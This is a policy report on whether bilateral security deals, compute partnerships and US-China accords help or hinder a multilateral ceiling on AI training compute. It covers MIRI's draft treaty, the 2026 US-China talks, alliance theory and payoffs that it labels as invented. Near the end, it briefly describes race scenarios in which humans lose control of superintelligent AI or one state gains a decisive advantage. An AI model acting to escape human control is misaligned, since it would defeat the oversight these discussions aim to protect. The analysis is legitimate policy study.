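# Whether bilateral security arrangements support or undermine multilateral limits on AI compute

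## The two kinds of agreement and where talks stand

States can use two kinds of agreement to manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A bilateral security arrangement is a deal between two states that affects their security, such as a promise by one to defend the other, a sale of restricted technology, or a rule of conduct between rivals. A multilateral limit is a set of general rules that binds many states at once. Here it means a ceiling on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. States already have many bilateral arrangements, but no common limit on compute is in force. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether bilateral deals make such a limit more or less likely, and the answer may well depend on the type of deal.

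### Why compute, and what a limit would contain

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over data, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Training also takes data and algorithms, but governments can hardly police those, since an algorithm can be emailed abroad. The chips that run the operations are easier to police because inspectors can count them, very few firms can make them, and a leading model takes many thousands of them, in buildings with conspicuous power supplies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

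The United States and China also hold most of the world's AI computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

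A register of hardware by location would miss some users, because a company in one country can rent computing power in another over the internet. FLOP are also an imperfect measure of danger. As algorithms improve, developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling would gradually permit more capable models than its makers intended.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built by present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a limit in some detail. Its Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* goes through the fifteen articles. The draft centres on three thresholds for training. The right-hand column below gives a rough estimate of how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each one, assuming each chip has a peak speed of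 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of it.

| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft | Time needed by 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Developers report the run and admit monitors | About 18 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | No post-training (further training of an existing model) | About 6 months |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | About 5 years |

The draft's second limit is on hardware. States would have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a facility open to inspectors. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. An owner who stayed just under the limit would need about five years to complete a training run large enough to break the ban, so the limit on unmonitored chips does much to enforce the limit on training. The obvious way to evade these limits is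 to link many small clusters over a network, and the draft's research restrictions cover that technique. Other articles put chip factories and chip sales under supervision. A technical body would revise the thresholds as algorithms improved.

By MIRI's account, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The ban would therefore start at less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which the public first used in 2023. A state that signed would give up new frontier models altogether, and would want to be very sure that its rivals had done the same.

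Compute limits do not have to be this low. States could slow growth by setting a ceiling above the largest existing training runs, or they could cap unmonitored chips without restricting training. A limit can also begin with only two parties. MIRI's draft would start as an agreement between the United States and China, which this report calls an accord between rivals, and become a multilateral limit as other countries joined.

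### Guarantees, compute partnerships and accords between rivals

Bilateral security arrangements come in three forms that bear on compute in quite different ways.

A security guarantee is a promise by one state to defend or protect another. Under the 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan, for example, both countries undertake to act against an armed attack on either of them in territory under Japanese administration. The treaty does not deal with chips, and it could affect a compute limit only indirectly, by changing what the protected state feels it needs to build for itself. The United States is keeping such commitments while it talks to China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China and insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, where it has "very close alliances", according to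 The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

In a compute partnership, one state gives another access to advanced chips, data centres or models, subject to security conditions. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced one in May 2025, which gave the Emirates a way to obtain advanced American chips. In return, the Emirates agreed to prevent others from getting them. The deal affects compute directly because it puts large amounts of it in a country that had little.

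Some American technology deals are multilateral. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, and it had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Although it is multilateral, its declaration is nonbinding and its purpose is to secure supply, so it brings its members no nearer to a limit on AI compute.

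An accord between rivals is a deal between states that do not trust each other and do not expect to. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Accords of this kind do not involve transferring chips. They could limit compute, or they could only help two governments avoid misreading each other, which is roughly what the September agreement does.

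Evidence about one of these forms does not easily apply to the others. Even if guarantees made states more willing to accept limits, chip deals might not, because unlike guarantees they increase the recipient's stock of compute.

### Before, with or after

The other variable is sequencing, the order in which states make bilateral arrangements and negotiate a limit. Suppose a middle power (a state other than the United States and China with some economic, military or supply-chain leverage over AI) wants both protection and chips. Its patron could grant them before any talks on a limit. The patron could instead offer them together with the limit, in a package that the state gets only by joining. Or negotiators could set the limit first and leave states to form partnerships afterwards, within its rules.

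States can choose whether a bilateral arrangement comes before or after a multilateral compute limit only if they have yet to make the arrangement. America's Asian alliances are decades old, the compute partnerships date from 2025, and Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026. These all precede any such limit, and the open question is whether their parties could adapt them to one that came later.

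### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no major agreement, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a standing dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. Bessent added that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times.

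Trump and Xi settled both points during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two items from the Chinese side. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, and said one session had already been held.

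Officials who negotiate tariffs also run the talks on AI. But shortly before the summit, Khaama Press reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said the proposed AI discussions did not include export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the trade measure that matters most for compute.

Export controls are a one-sided limit on compute. The United States restricts what Chinese buyers can get but leaves its own developers free to expand, whereas a shared limit would restrict them too. The two governments probably could not discuss a shared ceiling without discussing export controls, because Beijing would presumably ask whether the controls would continue under it.

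There is still a case for leaving export controls out of the dialogue. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want it to remain a modest exchange of technical practice on topics such as cybersecurity and weapons misuse. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and they expressly oppose an arms-control-style deal. Their advice probably makes the dialogue easier to sustain. But it also makes the dialogue less useful as a first step towards a compute limit, because such a limit would itself be an arms-control-style deal.

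Meanwhile, on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule also brought closer scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The rivalry therefore directly affects the terms on which third countries can buy chips.

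Three days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. The evidence for this understanding is thin, since it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would check compliance. Even if fully implemented, the understanding would restrict one use of AI without limiting how much compute a state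 could have.

Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen understanding contains a commitment to slow development, a ceiling on training runs or chips, or a promise to negotiate such a ceiling. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump's later remarks were mixed. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

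That lead complicates proposals to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for "pacing" frontier development, and the heads of rival companies backed him. He also wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead of China, and should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If nobody can say how large the lead must be, a slowdown that depends on it can be postponed indefinitely. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that when a safety measure also aims to preserve American leadership, Chinese officials are likely to weigh its competitive effects along with its safety benefits. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China,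 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai described a paradox in which both sides may become less secure the harder they seek security through technological advantage.

Senior Chinese specialists have rejected a general slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the South China Morning Post, reported these remarks. It also reported that at the start of December the status of the September agreement's dialogue and incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Two weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks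 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Past experience with direct lines between Washington and Beijing is not encouraging. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a notification system can start without mutual trust and requires only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought such a system was well within reach but expected it to change little about the competition itself. Both judgements seem right, and they suggest an accord that would be easy to reach but fall far short of a limit on AI compute. More may follow, as Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for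 the fourth time that year.

### The United Nations, the Paris Call and two rival groupings

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the country's AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2026, the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported that month.

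The UN dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, and its scientific advisory panel chose to make no policy recommendations. Governments' priorities may be a bigger obstacle to limits on compute. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many states want to expand their use of AI before limiting it, which helps explain why a compute partnership appeals to them and why a ceiling might not.

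A smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November: six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which together have nine-tenths of the large-scale compute, did not sign, and their accord with each other is not open to anyone else.

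The United States and China are also each gathering partners. At the Pax Silica summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. These groups may lead to common rules or to two blocs, and their members have had few occasions so far to show which.

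### What the debate draws on

No study has been able to test directly whether bilateral arrangements help or hinder a limit on AI compute, because no such limit exists yet. Writers instead draw on three literatures. Work on AI policy supplies the facts about chips and the draft treaties. International relations theory offers general claims about why states keep or break promises, usually worked out in models with simple assumptions. The history of arms control provides cases in which states tried to combine private assurances with common limits, above all the naval treaties between the world wars and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though the weapons involved differ from AI in obvious ways.

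Four positions emerge from this material. One is that states should settle security partnerships first, because a government that feels protected and supplied can accept a ceiling it would otherwise refuse. Opponents reply that such partnerships make a limit harder to reach, because each one spreads chips, deepens the division into blocs and gives more governments and companies a stake in growth. A third group would write the bilateral deals into the treaty itself, so that a state receives protection or chips only if it joins and complies. A fourth argues that the United States and China should agree between themselves first and bring in the others afterwards, because the two countries hold nearly all the compute a limit would cover.

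## The case for settling security partnerships first

The case for settling security partnerships before a compute limit is that governments usually want to know who will protect them before they give up a means of defence. France demanded security first in the disarmament talks between the world wars for this reason. Few writers on AI defend this sequence outright. More of them want partnerships to keep the United States ahead, and some expect a secure lead to make limits easier to negotiate later. The strongest case for partnerships first therefore draws on proposals with other aims and on research on alliances that predates modern AI.

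### How protection could lower the price of consent

Most American allies are middle powers with no frontier AI of their own, since the whole European Union has only about 5 per cent of global AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The government of such a country fears that a rival could obtain much better AI and use it for coercion or attack, and that the ally that has such AI could refuse to help or cut off access. A national AI programme offers some insurance against both dangers and should also bring in money.

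The state would give up that programme by signing a compute limit, or at least the chance of taking it to the frontier, but it would gain from its rivals being under the same limit. If the loss is larger than the gain, somebody has to make up the difference before the state will sign.

Some invented numbers show how a security guarantee could change the compensation a state needs to accept limits. Suppose its AI programme is worth 9 to the state, 6 for security and 3 for the economy, while restraint by its rivals is worth 4. The state then needs compensation worth 5 to sign. Now suppose an ally promises to defend the state, and the government thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the promise will hold. If it holds, the programme adds nothing to the state's security, so the programme's expected security value falls from 6 to 1.5 and the compensation needed falls from 5 to 0.5. If the ally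 also assures access to its own models, and this replaces 2 of the 3 units of economic value, the state gains by signing even without compensation. But if the government thinks the promise has only a 25 per cent chance of holding, the guarantee alone reduces the compensation needed only to 3.5.

The promise is worth this much only if the ally could still protect the state against a rival with far better AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. His reasons are that the attacker could never test a disarming first strike and that the defender could use decoys and other delivery systems. If he is right, a nuclear guarantee should keep much of its value.

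Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to matter far more. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen against modern marines. If so, a second-rate national programme would protect nobody, and only an ally at the frontier could help. Both views favour a guarantee over a national programme, though for nearly opposite reasons. But Amodei's view also implies that a state relying on its ally's lead in AI has a reason to oppose any compute limit that would shrink that lead.

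The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has made the best-developed argument for the other half of the bargain, assured access. Its *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends that the United States keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, and supply less powerful computing to partners around the world. It also recommends giving partners access to useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning frontier computing that a state controls itself. CNAS warns that relying too much on restrictions could increase that demand. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, a rule the Trump administration has since rescinded. Even close allies have called for computing that does not come from the United States.

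This is a strategic judgement, and CNAS does not measure how much access reduces a partner's demand for its own frontier compute. CNAS also aims to extend American leadership and crowd out China. A partner that took the offer would hold back from the frontier while the United States continued to expand. Some allies would not hold back either. CNAS wants Australia and the United Kingdom as frontier partners, partly because they could help overcome shortages in the United States, such as of energy for data centres. The CNAS plan might therefore make a limit easier for a country such as Brazil to accept, but it would not help win the consent of the United States, which has three-quarters of the compute.

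### Abandonment and entrapment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder made how far a government trusts its ally a central question of his work. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), he described allies as fearing both abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags the state into a conflict over interests the state does not share. Moving closer to an ally reduces the risk of abandonment but increases the risk of entrapment.

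Fear of abandonment gives a state a reason to keep its own compute. Leppo, in research at the University of Georgia, surveyed South Korean citizens and found that unreliable partners reduced their trust in an alliance agreement and made them want less military integration. The survey did not ask about AI, but governments have since seen how easily they can lose access to it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the government caused two of America's most capable models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. An ally that had chosen access over a programme of its own would have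 had no alternative.

The same fear of losing a protector can also lead a government to accept a limit because the protector asks for it. This is more likely when the protector is plainly committed to the region and wants the limit for its own reasons, and less likely when the limit looks like part of a retreat.

Snyder's second point, which concerns that danger, is that a state's choices about its allies interact with its choice between firmness and conciliation towards an opponent. If the United States offered China a shared ceiling on compute, Japan and South Korea might wonder what else it was prepared to concede. Firmness towards China would reassure them but make the ceiling harder to negotiate. If the United States confirmed its guarantees first, it could conciliate China while alarming its allies less. This is probably the best argument for the sequence, and unlike the argument about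 national programmes, it applies even to allies that would never build frontier AI.

Settling security partnerships first is the wrong order, however, for a government that fears entrapment, which means being drawn into an ally's conflict. A country that hosts American data centres or enforces American chip controls could find itself in a US–China confrontation that it had wanted to avoid. A shared limit on compute should appeal to such a country because it would lower the stakes of the rivalry. A closer partnership would not, and the country might even want some compute of its own so that it could refuse its ally's requests.

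It is hard to know whether today's middle powers fear abandonment or entrapment more. Snyder's *Alliance politics* develops the theory further using twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies, with cases from 1879 to 1914. Those allies could desert each other, but none could switch off a service that another's economy depended on. Dependence on foreign models probably makes abandonment the larger worry, at least for countries that use AI heavily.

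### Chips, machines and energy as leverage

Reassurance could persuade a willing but nervous state to sign. Partnerships might also pressure states that would otherwise refuse, because some partners control what every AI developer needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. A supplier that acted alone would lose business to competitors. If the suppliers agreed on a common position before the talks, they could offer chips, equipment and power to states that accepted a limit and withhold them from any that refused.

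Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a similar mechanism in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common technical standards. Companies would join to win government contracts at better prices and to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The standards would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI but would not cap compute. Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control suits AI badly because inspectors would need intrusive access to military and economic secrets. Their proposal shows how exclusion could hold a group together, but it is not an argument for a compute ceiling.

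China is the country most likely to hold out. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. If the United States did this by withholding chips and equipment, partners that joined it would strengthen the threat, because China would have fewer other places to buy them.

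The threat of exclusion has two weaknesses. First, China is trying to do without foreign suppliers, and CNAS estimates that it has invested close to $100 billion through its state semiconductor fund. Each year of exclusion gives Beijing more reason to continue, so if the coalition takes years to assemble, its threat may be weaker by the time talks begin. Second, the threat gives China no reason to accept a limit if it expects the chip controls to continue anyway. The suppliers would have to be willing to sell to China after it joined, and many supporters of the controls do not intend that.

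### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei has proposed the fullest version of such a coalition. In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the chip supply chain needed governing. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, developed these arguments into a plan. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI. They would also spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonising medical approvals so that new drugs reached patients sooner.

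In return, members would coordinate their rules on dangerous models and would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards "in exchange for the enormous benefits of membership". Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

This arrangement trades protection and technology for restraint, but the restraint is not a limit on compute. Under the domestic rules that Amodei wants other countries to match, a training run above a certain size triggers mandatory testing, and the government can block a model that presents unacceptable risks. A developer whose models passed could keep making them larger. The coalition would also increase its members' supply of chips. In June, Amodei mainly wanted democracies to lead, and he thought a coalition would leave them well placed to outcompete repressive regimes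 even if the rest of the world never joined.

His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave restraint a larger place. He proposed that companies in democracies first coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he did not insist on that order. He argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first agreements with China would be narrow, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. A more ambitious one would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

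By November, Amodei was more specific about what he opposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than cap computing power. Over the year, he moved towards restraint but not towards a compute limit. His company would also benefit from the coalition, which would give it a market for its models and keep chips from its Chinese competitors.

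Whether security partnerships could bring Dario Amodei to support a pause depends on why he rejects one. Verification and reassurance might eventually change his mind if he objects only because authoritarian states would not pause, but no partnership will if he thinks a pause would be wrong even with everyone in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say which reason he holds, and suspects he would oppose even a universal pause.

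The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a more basic criticism, that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The newspaper draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version of the race, called Trust, both players would prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat, so reassurance could help. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The newspaper places Amodei's September essay in Subversion, which in the model ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. This is only a model, and chip controls could still gain time, but it doesn't support the idea that denying China chips would make it want a limit.

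Other supporters of a lead expect it to help with diplomacy. Anthropic, in scenarios for 2028 published in May 2026, considers successful engagement with China on safety most likely if the United States defends its advantage in compute. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time and leverage in international negotiations, though they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. CNAS treats the lead as the goal. Salib comes closest to using leverage to obtain a limit, since he would trade throttling for pacing, but he proposes a deal with China, not partnerships with allies. None of them has specified when the United States should stop extending its lead and start using it to bargain.

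### When protection makes a treaty seem unnecessary

One objection is that a state which already feels safe may not bother with a treaty. The earlier arithmetic missed this because it reduced the value of the state's own programme once an ally had promised protection, but kept the value of rivals' restraint at 4. A protected state has less to fear from its rivals, so their restraint should also be worth less to it. If the guarantee has a 75 per cent chance of holding, that value falls from 4 to 1.

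The table shows the corrected figures for what two states would need in return for their consent. The first state is the one in the original example. The second could build only a weak programme, worth 2 for security instead of 6. The numbers are still invented.

| | No partnership | Guarantee | Guarantee and access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| State able to build a strong programme | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
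| State able to build only a weak one | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee still helps with the first state, though less than before. It makes a limit harder to reach with the second, because it lowers the value of rivals' restraint by 3 and the value of the state's own programme by only 1.5. Most middle powers probably resemble the second state, since they lack the computing power to build rival frontier models. Access to models helps more than a guarantee in this example, because it replaces some of the economic value of a national programme without reducing the state's interest in restraining its rivals. On these assumptions, the CNAS offer of applications would support a compute limit more than a defence treaty would, if partners could count on lasting access.

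The objection is weaker for governments whose main fear is AI itself. An ally that promises to respond to an attack cannot guarantee that no developer anywhere will lose control of a powerful system, so a state it protects would still want a limit. How much the state wants one in practice depends on how seriously its government takes that risk, and in July many governments told the United Nations that they cared more about building capacity than about safety.

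The protector also cannot assume that a secure ally will do as it asks. Snyder thought that allies feared abandonment and entrapment less in a world of two superpowers than in one of many great powers, and he saw this as a major reason for the persistent quarrels within NATO in the early 1980s. Allies that did not expect the United States to leave were freer to disagree with it. The distribution of AI compute is also close to bipolar. A country confident of American protection would risk little by refusing an American request to cap its data centres.

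Protection may make a state more reckless. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the harm. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, gives the example of Austria–Hungary in 1914, which made humiliating demands of Serbia because it could rely on Germany. In AI, a protected government might cut off supplies to a rival more abruptly than it would dare to alone, or hold out for better terms in treaty talks. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that a protector's support can encourage an ally to act more aggressively, but attempts to restrain the ally can make it doubt the alliance and leave.

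Supporters of partnerships can reply that the protector could make its help conditional. It could promise to defend the ally and keep its own models available to it for as long as the ally stayed under an agreed compute limit. Work on the ethics of alliances gives some support for conditions. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its duty of collective defence if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it has no way to reduce that risk.

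A general escape clause of this kind would weaken reassurance, because the protected state could not be sure how its ally would judge the danger. A condition on compute should weaken it less, because the protected state itself decides whether to stay under the ceiling, and inspectors can count its chips. The nearest precedent for such a bargain is the set of US nuclear guarantees to allies without nuclear weapons.

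The remaining difficulty is that if the partnership comes first, the two governments have to write a condition about a limit that nobody has negotiated yet. They could set an interim ceiling or oblige the protected state to join any later limit that its protector also accepted. The second option seems easy for both sides to accept, since the protected state would never have to hold back alone. Without such a clause, the protector would have to threaten later to withdraw protection it had already given, and few governments would believe that the United States would leave a valuable ally undefended over the size of its data centres. A threat to stop selling chips is easier to believe, because chips arrive in batches and the supplier can hold back the next one.

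## The case that security partnerships make limits harder to reach

A compute limit would achieve little without China, and the main argument against security partnerships is that they make China less willing to sign one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, calls the United States and China essential to any deal and argues that a deal must accommodate both countries' strategic interests. An American partnership with Japan or the United Arab Emirates might make the partner more willing to accept a limit, but it also strengthens the side that China fears. Critics also worry that the partners could end up with a financial stake in expanding compute and little freedom to push for limits.

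### How reassuring one state alarms another

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, as Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald assured Japan that nobody wanted it to be insecure. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also threaten Japan's coast and trade.

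The security dilemma is worse when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is especially hard with AI chips, since the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a hacking tool the next. If the United States helps an ally build a large data centre, Chinese planners have to assume that Washington could use it in a crisis. China has lived with most of America's Asian alliances for decades, so a new compute partnership probably alarms it more than an old security guarantee does.

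Jervis treats the choice between restraint and competition as a game with four outcomes. The table gives invented values for what each outcome might be worth to China. The bottom row shows how likely American compliance would have to be for China to gain by signing.

| Outcome | No partnerships | Partnerships make American cheating more dangerous | Partnerships also make an open race worse for China |
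|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the United States holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither holds back | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only China holds back | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of American compliance that China needs | 50% | 75% | 50% |

In the middle column, chips in allied countries would let the United States get further ahead before China noticed the cheating, so China needs more confidence before it signs. In the last column, the partnerships also make China more likely to lose an open race, which gives it a reason to want a limit. The two effects cancel out in this example. In general, partnerships make China less willing to sign only if they increase the danger of American cheating more than they increase American strength in an open race.

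Inspection could make limits easier to reach. Jervis thought it could ease the security dilemma by giving states warning of coming dangers, and a treaty that opened the partners' data centres to inspectors would make those centres less useful for cheating. This whole argument assumes that China prefers mutual restraint to a lead of its own. If it would rather race ahead while the United States held back, no degree of confidence in American restraint would persuade it to accept limits in a single round of this game.

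Governments often fail to see how their alliances look to other countries. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that NATO's founding treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and implied that any country that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. Officials who think this way about AI partnerships will take China's objections as further proof that they need the partnerships.

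### Beijing's objection to exclusive groups

China has publicly objected to both technology blocs and military alliances. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) criticizes "a certain country", evidently the United States, for strengthening its alliances in the Asia-Pacific and exercising extended deterrence (threatening retaliation on an ally's behalf).

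The same white paper accuses a handful of countries of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". If the United States and its partners drafted a compute ceiling among themselves and then presented it to everyone else, Beijing could make the same accusation. In a September 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that AI governance must not become the preserve of wealthy nations.

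Statements like these are weak evidence of what China would sign. Its government would gain from looser American alliances whether or not it intended to accept a limit. It also has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had grown from 29 to 38 member countries by August 2026, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's actions also suggest more flexibility than its statements do. It agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel in September with every American alliance in Asia still in place, and Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Partnerships evidently do not prevent modest accords, though a ceiling on compute would require much larger concessions from Beijing.

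The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts more blame on American policy. It argues that trying to deny China chips has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, because no rules can be globally acceptable without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The chip controls also drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and the essay expected Washington to make chip buyers agree to keep the hardware away from Chinese firms. On this account, bilateral deals do harm mainly by enforcing the controls, so a partnership that did not require the partner to exclude China might do less harm.

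### The "Vassal's Wager"

Partnerships may also serve the partners poorly. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. They assume that once AI can do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. The lead eventually becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the country could impose its will on all rivals indefinitely. The race can also end with humans losing control of the AI, or with a lagging country starting a war because it expects to lose everything by waiting.

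A middle power has little chance of winning this race and cannot stop it alone. It can ally itself with one superpower and hope for the best, a strategy that the four researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war, and then keep respecting the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If each of these conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones had been, the wager would succeed about 24 per cent of the time.

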